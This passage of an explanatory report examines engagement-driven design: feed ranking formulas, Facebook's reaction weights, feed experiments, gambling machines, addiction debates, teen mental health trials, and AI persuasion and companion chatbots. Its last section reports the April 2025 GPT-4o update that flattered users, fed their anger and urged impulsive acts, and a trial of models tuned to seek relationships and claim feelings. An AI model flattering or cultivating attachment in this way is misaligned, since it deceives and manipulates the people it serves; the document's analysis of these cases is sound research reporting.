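The effects on opinion had mostly faded five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the researchers did not test this.

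Outside a paid study, a campaign would first have to get people to chat for 14 minutes. The experiments also compared the AI with strangers who had to type every message from scratch, so a trusted friend or a canvasser at the door might do better. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

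The AI systems in these experiments followed a general strategy that had worked well in earlier research. A developer could instead train a model on thousands of conversations, each labelled with how far it changed a person's mind. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the study, does not let the researchers share most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train such a model.

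## Social media feeds and like counts

Social networks sell users' attention to advertisers, so they have to hold it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) puts Facebook's 2020 revenue at $86 billion, nearly all of it from selling users' attention. Unlike a food company or a film studio, a network makes little of what its customers consume. Users and publishers supply the posts, and the network selects which ones each person sees.

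### How a feed chooses its posts

Ranking software first gathers candidate posts, such as recent ones from accounts the user follows. A trained model then estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post, such as clicking or commenting. The software multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

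The highest-scoring posts appear at the top. Engineers retrain the model on what the user does next.

Suppose a feed ranks posts by the user's predicted chance of clicking, with a weight of 1, plus the predicted chance of commenting, with a weight of 10. Post A explains how to mend a bicycle, and a user has a 30% chance of clicking on it and a 1% chance of commenting. Post B insults cyclists, and the same user has a 20% chance of clicking and a 4% chance of commenting. A scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and B scores 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, so B goes first. Users might well rate A higher if asked, but the formula doesn't include those ratings. Retraining on more data doesn't help, because it only makes the software better at predicting clicks and comments.

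Negative weights can change the order. If one reader in 200 would report post B, and a report has a weight of −50, B loses 0.25 points and falls below A.

Real systems work in much the same way. X, formerly Twitter, describes its score as a sum of weights times predicted probabilities. According to the trade site PPC Land, X released its current ranking code in January 2026, replacing many hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, its parent company's AI. The site also reports that the model predicts 15 actions, including blocking an author and reporting a post. Twitter's documentation from 2023 gave some of the weights, and CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relayed a former Facebook data scientist's reading of them. A like was worth half a retweet, while a reply that the author answered was worth 75 retweets. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score, but weights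 this large also give writers a strong incentive to start arguments and join in.

Infinite scroll and autoplay also make it easy to keep using a feed. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, so there is no last page at which to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer prevents it, so the viewer has to decide to stop but not to continue. Both features remove pauses in which somebody might notice the time, without making any single post more attractive. The variety of posts also helps prevent boredom, much as a variety of dishes keeps people eating longer than a single dish would.

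Autoplay also inflates recorded viewing time, because some of it comes from people who were slow to stop a video that started by itself. A model trained on viewing time cannot distinguish this from interest.

### Approval as a number

In a small group, people judge whether others approve of them from faces, remarks and offers of help. These signs are vague, but they come from people who will meet again. A like count is exact and usually public, and it can run into the millions. But tapping a button commits nobody to anything, so the count is another causal failure: it can rise without giving the user a more secure place in any group.

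Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect people's posting as food affects a rat's lever-pressing. Rats press faster when rewards come at a higher rate, because every delay then costs them more. Posting takes effort too, so the best gap between posts balances the effort of posting often against the likes missed by waiting. In a simple version of this trade-off, a person with a gap of *t* between posts faces a cost of

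*C*/*t* + *Rt*

where *C* is the effort of a post and *R* the average rate of reward. The cost is lowest when *t* = √(*C*/*R*), so if the reward rate quadruples, the best gap halves.

The team applied a learning model of this kind to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. On Instagram, the model fit about 70% of users better than a model in which likes made no difference. Gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was 8% for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. A 1% rise in the reward rate shortened the gaps on Instagram by 0.34%, less than the 0.5% the simple formula gives.

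People might post more and get more likes for some other reason, such as an interesting holiday. Lindström and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that the researchers had set in advance. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each earned 0 to 9 likes than when each earned 10 to 19. So likes influence how often people post, but only fairly modestly, and one group of users hardly responded to them at all. The study doesn't show that users were addicted, or that likes are a stronger stimulus than praise from a friend. Users with many followers seemed to value each like less, which suggests that the desire for approval has some limit.

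### Outrage

Likes might also influence what people post. Some psychologists think that people who get likes for expressing moral outrage learn to express more of it. Lindström and colleagues think their model describes a plausible mechanism for this, though they measured when people posted, not how angry the posts were.

*Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of research on online morality, argues that outrage has an evolutionary explanation: sympathy for victims and a desire to punish wrongdoers helped people who lived in small groups and depended on each other. The internet now connects more than five billion people, so there is always a new offence somewhere. Beyond this change in environment, software that ranks posts by engagement could select the offences that provoke people most.

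An early study by William Brady and colleagues found that each moral-emotional word in a tweet raised its expected retweets by about 20%, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. Attempts to replicate such results had mixed success, and users may simply have followed angry accounts. To address the second problem, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

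Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, although they slightly preferred its tweets overall. This is good evidence that the ranking favoured anger beyond the effect of users' own choices of whom to follow. However, the data cover only one platform in February 2023 and provide little evidence about whether the tweets changed anybody's views for long.

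### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best record of how a ranking formula can encourage anger comes from Facebook. In 2017, comments, likes and reshares were falling, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. In January 2018 the company announced that it would favour posts that start conversations, particularly among friends and family. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

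In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with the company's own experiments. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment with roughly five or more different words earned 30. The company could then adjust the points for how close the people were, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

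Even with the multipliers, an article that started a quarrel could outscore a family photo. If friends' likes count in full, a photo with 100 of them earns 100 points. If 20 strangers each leave a long comment on a provocative article, it earns 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points, whether the comments are friendly or hostile. The survey had asked which interactions people valued, but apparently not what the posts or comments contained. Many respondents had also put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare still counted for at least five likes.

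Publishers noticed the effects within months. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on animals and self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13%. But an internal Facebook memo that November found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and it compared such posts to fast food.

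*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) found a similar pattern in a field experiment on Facebook. Ads with opposing comments drew significantly more interactions and link clicks than ads with supportive comments. The researchers gave each version the same budget and set Facebook to maximize the number of people reached rather than engagement, which made it less likely that the platform would show one version to a more responsive audience.

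Political parties adapted too. Facebook researchers who visited Europe reported in April 2019 that one Polish party had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, a change the party blamed on the new algorithm. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid them but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The parties could see from their figures which posts succeeded, though politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own decisions.

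Facebook's platform could become angrier without anyone at the company wanting it to. The company used points as a proxy for meaningful conversation, and publishers and political parties found ways to earn points without starting such conversations. In the terms of Goodhart's law, this is an adversarial failure.

The company's later decisions are harder to attribute to ignorance. By 2020 its data scientists had identified one cause, a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook removed the boost for civic and health information that spring, and early tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed going further, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing, but according to one employee, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the new measure). The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported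 that the "angry" emoji had counted for five likes since 2017. Facebook cut its value to 1.5 likes and then, in late 2020, to zero.

It is unclear whether the change made people spend more time on Facebook. Fortune (2018) reported a drop of roughly 5% at the end of January 2018, and Hagey and Horwitz also describe a decline. But Metz quotes an internal note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that increased during 2018. Comments and daily users were higher than they would have been without the change, which was what the company most wanted.

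Facebook's spokesman answered that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that outside researchers found Republican groups gained engagement from late 2018, but cautioned they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

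Experiments can show more directly how a feed affects its users. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give consenting users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one, did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshares, reduced posts from like-minded sources or hid political ads also found no effect on it.

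Turning off an algorithmic feed may not reverse its effects. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Germain Gauthier, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and more conservative in their political opinions, while moving the other way had no comparable effect, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). Neither move changed affective polarization.

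PsyPost (2026) reports that the researchers suspected early exposure to the algorithm has a lasting effect on behaviour. For example, people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and posts from those accounts then fill their chronological feed as well. This could help explain why the 2020 experiment found no effect on attitudes, since its participants had already used the algorithm. But X's algorithm favoured conservative content and activists over news outlets, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

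Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts down people's X feeds for ten days, which reduced polarization by about 2 degrees on a 100-point "feeling thermometer". *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes that showing people more of these posts increased polarization.

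In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They tried five alternative rankings, including some that raised posts showing compassion or reasoning and one that inserted news from credible sources.

| Experiment | Change | Effect on use | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
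| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | Algorithm to chronological | Substantially less time | No detectable change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Chronological to algorithm | More engagement | More conservative opinions, same polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Algorithm to chronological | No comparable effect | No comparable effect |
| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings, pooled | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

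A change of 1.5 degrees is small, though it equals about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. The result only just passed the usual test of significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if there were no real effects. The result's similarity to Piccardi's makes chance a less likely explanation. Users also reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, which had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

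The extra time people spent on X is surprising if its algorithm had already found the posts that hold people longest. X may have been ranking posts more for replies and reposts than for time spent, or its engineers may not have found the best ranking. Either way, a company can run enormous numbers of tests and still miss a feed that is less hostile and holds attention slightly better.

These experiments give stronger evidence that feed algorithms affect how much people use a platform and what they see there than that they affect people's politics. Political opinions moved in one direction on one platform, and feelings about the other party moved by a degree or two. These results count against the idea that algorithms can change people's politics at will, or that a chronological feed would soon reduce political division.

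However, all of these studies changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. A Polish political party, for example, would keep writing negative posts to suit the old ranking, and participants in both groups would see them. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because creators would then adapt. The team also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Facebook's 2018 change reached the whole platform, so no comparable group of users kept the old feed.

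## Gambling machines, games and screens: the dispute over addiction and harm

Critics of social media often compare a feed to a slot machine, because users never know whether the next post will be worth seeing. Gambling machines are a useful starting point because hardly anyone disputes that some people become addicted to them, and gambling is the only activity that both main psychiatric manuals class as addictive.

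### How gambling machines keep people playing

Gambling machines pay out at random. People and animals rewarded unpredictably keep trying for longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. One likely reason is that they have little evidence that anything has changed. Somebody whose vending machine delivers nothing knows at once that it is broken. But if a gambling machine pays out on one spin in ten, there is a 12% chance that twenty spins in a row will all lose, so a player who has just lost twenty times has little reason to think the machine has stopped paying out.

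A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, and software can make near misses common. On a mechanical reel with 22 equally likely symbols, one of them the jackpot, the jackpot stops just above or below the winning line twice as often as on it. A computerized machine instead draws a number and displays the symbol that the designers assigned to it. If they assign one number to the jackpot and five to each of the blanks beside it, the jackpot stops just above or below the line ten times as often as on it.

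A hunter whose spear barely misses has some reason to try again, but a near miss on a gambling machine does not help predict the next spin. The psychologist Luke Clark and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers found near misses more unpleasant than other losses. Near misses still made them want to continue, at least when they had picked the winning symbol themselves. This is a good example of wanting without liking, though evidence is mixed on whether near misses make people play longer.

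The machines also present some losses as wins. A player who bets 5 cents on each of twenty lines and wins 30 cents on one of them has lost 70 cents, but the machine still flashes and plays music.

Faster play increases a player's average loss per hour, which is the stake times the number of spins per hour times the share of each bet that the machine keeps. At $1 a spin, 600 spins an hour and a share of 8%, the player loses an average of $48 an hour. At 900 spins an hour, the average loss rises to $72.

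The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many heavy players told her they now played mainly to stay in the "machine zone" rather than to win. They described a trance-like state in which they lost track of time and forgot their worries, and some found a big win irritating because it interrupted them. The industry tracked "time on device", and designers removed things that slowed play, such as handling coins. Many of Schüll's interviewees had serious gambling problems, so her fieldwork does not show how common the zone is among casual visitors.

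A small number of such players can supply much of the revenue. If 3% of players have a gambling problem and each loses twenty times as much as an ordinary player, they account for 38% of revenue. Real shares are hard to measure because gamblers misremember their losses. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, concluded in 2010 that people with gambling problems account for a large share of spending on machines, though its estimates varied widely. As with food recipes, keeping the machines that earn the most therefore favours those that work on people who cannot stop gambling.

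### The objection to gaming disorder

Some video games borrow from gambling by selling loot boxes, which contain randomly chosen items. Players who spend more on them tend to report more gambling problems, though people who already have such problems may find loot boxes more attractive. Most games involve no betting, however, and the World Health Organization's decision to recognize gaming disorder in ICD-11 was controversial.

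Espen Aarseth, who studies games, and more than twenty other researchers objected to the draft in an open debate paper in 2017. They argued that the research was poor, that experts did not agree on the symptoms, and that the proposal relied too heavily on criteria for drug addiction and gambling. A teenager who thinks about a game all day may just have a hobby, even though the same preoccupation with drugs would be a bad sign. The researchers feared that parents and doctors, already alarmed by games, would treat healthy children as ill.

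Suppose 1% of players have a real disorder, and a questionnaire detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 players, it will flag 9 of the 10 who have the disorder and about 50 who do not. Roughly six in seven positive results will be wrong, even though the questionnaire sounds accurate.

Supporters of the diagnosis, many of them clinicians, replied that some patients lose their schooling or jobs because they cannot stop playing. A recognized diagnosis makes it easier for these patients to get treatment and for researchers to compare cases. The final criteria also require loss of control and serious impairment, which addresses much of the concern about healthy players if doctors apply the criteria instead of relying on a questionnaire. But the criteria do not show whether gaming is the underlying problem. A depressed student may play all night because everything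 else feels too hard, and taking away the game would leave the depression untreated.

### Measuring addiction to social media

*Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that neither manual includes social media addiction. Researchers mostly measure it with short questionnaires. *Maladaptive personality traits and their relations with online behavior* describes a common type, which has one question for each of six features of addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Each answer scores from 1 to 5.

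The results depend heavily on the cut-off and the sample. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction and its association with sleep quality* classified 18.3% of 720 young students in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh as addicted because they scored at least 24 out of 30. Anyone who answers "often" to all six questions reaches that score, and no clinician checks whether their life has suffered.

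Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found a much lower rate among 380 American Instagram users, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). In their survey, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. Anderson told Caltech Magazine that the true rate is probably lower still, because a professional would not diagnose everyone at risk. He and Wood think most heavy use is habit. For example, someone may open Instagram whenever they sit down on a bus, without craving it or being unable to stop.

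The researchers suspect that news coverage encourages people to overestimate their addiction. Over three years, they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The label could therefore make it harder for people to change.

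Two per cent of the survey's 380 participants is only about eight people, and the participants' average age was 44, so the result is weak evidence about teenagers. A habit can also be harmful, and a company can exploit it, even if nobody meets the criteria for addiction.

Addiction scores also differ from time spent. Parry (2021) combined 106 results and found that people's estimates of their media use matched electronic logs only moderately, and scores for problematic use matched them even less. In Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, scores on one such questionnaire correlated with depression at 0.48 among young adults. Phone records of time and other measures of use correlated only weakly with symptoms. How people use social media may matter more than how long they use it. But depressed people may be more likely to report distress and failed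 attempts at self-control on any questionnaire, so part of the correlation may come from the questions themselves.

### Teenagers' mental health

The psychologist Jean Twenge brought the dispute about teenagers to a wide audience with her book *iGen* (2017), which argued that young people became unhappier as smartphones and social media spread. Haidt and Rausch (2026) make a broader case in *Social media is harming adolescents*. They separate whether social media is safe for teenagers today from the harder question of whether it caused the decline in teenagers' mental health during the 2010s.

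Their evidence for a decline covers many countries. Between 2015 and 2018, 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, an international school survey. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Purely American causes cannot explain this pattern, but other things changed internationally too, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the decline social media caused.

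Haidt and Rausch's safety concerns include harms that correlations with mood would not measure. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch also argue that society should not wait for near-certainty before acting, since delaying access would do little harm compared with leaving millions of children exposed. Delay would still have some drawbacks. In a Pew Research Center survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted or supported.

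In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who had signed the objection to gaming disorder with Aarseth, analyzed large surveys of teenagers. Researchers can measure well-being and technology use in many reasonable ways, and the choice can greatly change the result, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis and looked at the whole range of results. On average, technology use was linked to lower well-being, but so weakly that they compared it with the link between eating potatoes and well-being. Twenge, Haidt and others replied that grouping all screen use together, and boys with girls, had hidden a stronger link between social media and depression in girls.

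Studies of social media alone find somewhat stronger links, though still small ones. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) cites reviews with correlations of 0.11 to 0.17 between time on social media and depression. Squared, these correlations mean that time accounts for about 1 to 3% of the differences in depression between people. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026), a study of 365 adolescents with an average age of nearly 13, measures such as having an account or age of first use each accounted for about 1 to 5% of the differences in anxiety or depression.

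### How small correlations can hide serious harm

A small correlation can still mean a large difference in risk. One of the reviews that May and colleagues cite found that each extra daily hour on social media raised adolescents' likelihood of depressive symptoms by 13%. If these increases compound, an adolescent who uses social media for five hours a day is about 63% more likely to have symptoms than one who uses it for one hour. Time on social media can still explain only a few per cent of the differences between people, because depression has many other causes.

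Neither number shows that social media is responsible. Unhappy teenagers may go online for company or distraction, which would produce a correlation even if the apps were harmless. Poor measurement, however, can make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose depression correlates at 0.20 with the hours people really spend on social media, and their own estimates correlate at 0.5 with those hours. If the errors in the estimates are random, a survey that uses them will find a correlation of only 0.10.

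Correlations can also miss harm that affects everyone. If a class stops meeting after school because most pupils are on their phones, the pupil without a phone is lonely too, so comparing users with non-users shows little difference.

Experiments can deal with reverse causation, but their averages can hide a vulnerable minority. Suppose that giving up an app improves mood by one standard deviation for 6% of users and does nothing for the rest. The average improvement is 0.06 standard deviations, the same as if everyone improved by a barely noticeable 0.06, or if 10% improved by one standard deviation and 4% got worse by as much. Apps probably do help some users and harm others. In an internal study by Instagram's owner that Haidt and Rausch describe, one in three teenage girls said the app worsened their body image issues, while 22% said it improved their body image.

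### Paying people to leave

An early large experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The users reported slightly better well-being, and many kept using Facebook less afterwards, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

The researchers who led it later joined a much larger project, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. Because both groups deactivated their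 accounts, the six-week group had less reason to report feeling better just to please the researchers.

An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It is 22% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram effect is 15% as large. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

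| Evidence | Participants | Improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier experiments, combined by Allcott and colleagues | About 5,500 | 0.11 in well-being |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 17,802 | 0.060 in emotional state |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 13,480 | 0.041 in emotional state |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram, women aged 18–24 | Part of the Instagram sample | 0.111 in emotional state |
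| May and colleagues, ten trials | 1,491 | 0.25 in depression |

The result for young women tentatively supports Haidt's concern about girls. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the age and sex groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Heavier users did not benefit detectably more than lighter ones, which is somewhat surprising if excessive use is the main problem.

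Participants also switched to other apps. Deactivation cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9. People who deactivated Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Facebook or Instagram with using TikTok, YouTube and other apps, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if people spent that time with friends.

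The effect in the ten trials that May and colleagues combined was 0.25, about six times the improvement in depression alone in the Facebook experiment (0.039). Some of these trials restricted several platforms, and most participants were young women. But small trials give erratic results, and participants who know they are meant to feel better may say that they do. The larger experiments are better evidence about leaving one platform, while the effect of leaving all of them at once remains uncertain.

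In late 2025, Calvert and colleagues reported even more striking drops after a one-week break, of 24.8% in young adults' depression scores and 16.1% in their anxiety scores. However, the 295 of 373 participants who took the break had chosen to do so, and the analysis compared their scores with their own earlier ones, so the improvement might have had other causes. Participants' symptoms were also typically very mild at the start. The median depression score was 4 out of 27, so a fall of a quarter from there is one point.

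### What evidence would settle it

None of these experiments tested what would happen if a whole group of friends left together. According to NYU Stern's summary, Haidt and Rausch describe social media as a "collective action trap" because a teenager who leaves alone risks losing touch with everyone else. If they are right, experiments on individuals underestimate the benefit of leaving together. But the experiments could also overestimate it, since someone who leaves alone can still hear the news from friends who stayed.

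The best evidence about whole groups comes from Facebook's gradual introduction to American colleges in 2004 and 2005. According to Allcott and colleagues, Luca Braghieri and his colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook had no news feed then, so its effect today could be very different.

A more convincing trial would assign whole schools at random, follow pupils under 18 for at least a year and log what they used. This would be expensive. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations takes roughly 8,700 people if researchers assign each of them separately. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil from a school adds less information. If differences between schools account for just 1% of the variation, a trial in schools of 500 would need about 52,000 pupils across 105 schools. Detecting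 an effect twice as large would take a quarter as many pupils.

Some planned trials would fill part of the gap. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* (2026) describes one that will randomly assign groups of young people who know each other. Most earlier research comes from the United States and Western Europe, so Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks.

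Even a very large trial would not identify the people whom social media harms most, because each participant's mood might have changed anyway. Researchers would have to switch the same people's access off and on several times and see whose symptoms repeatedly changed with it. To establish addiction, clinicians would also need to interview those people about whether they had tried and failed to stop, and how continued use had harmed them.

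## Chatbots and AI companions tuned to be liked

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, whereas a feed can only rank posts that somebody has already written. Many chatbots invite the person to rate the reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings to train the next version. If people tend to approve of flattery, that version will probably flatter them more.

### How ratings can train flattery

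Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good replies. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, software scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings.

Suppose users see two replies to their business plans, one frank and one flattering but otherwise just as good, and prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score flattery slightly higher. In a common form of reinforcement learning, full training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by

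(55/45)^*k*

where *k* is larger the less the developer penalizes the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. If 10% of replies were flattering before training, 45% will be at *k* = 10 and 86% at *k* = 20. A slight preference among users can therefore produce a model that flatters almost everyone.

A company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot brings the most users back the next day can favour versions that encourage attachment, just as a food company that keeps its best-selling recipes can favour those that encourage compulsive eating.

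### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

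The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

The usual checks before release did not prevent this. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, so they had no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded.

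The case is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings specifically. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and described no experiment that removed only the rating signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned that it already used thumbs-up ratings in training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

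### A month with a friendlier model

The update lasted only a few days, so it cannot show what a more ingratiating chatbot does to people over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity while it writes. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

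The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, about 400 for each version of the model. They talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave about half of them a model that could use summaries of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

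The table compares participants who had either of the two relationship-seeking versions with those who had either of the two relationship-avoiding ones. Most of the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not detectable) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
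| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not detectable) |

In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Developers usually train on ratings of single conversations, which in this trial would have overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold.

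Participants seemed to want the model more over time. Their sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones, even as they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that wanting and liking had diverged. But sadness at a parting measures attachment as much as wanting, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. They were also paid for each week they completed, so the trial cannot show whether they would have chosen to use it increasingly often.

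About 23% of participants became sadder at parting while liking the model less. Some of them may have answered erratically, since 14% showed the opposite pattern. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the worrying pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and about one more for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters.

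The confidence interval for the difference in emotional health between the two chatbot styles ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any effect of style is probably smaller than the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook. This does not show that talking to a chatbot makes no difference. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

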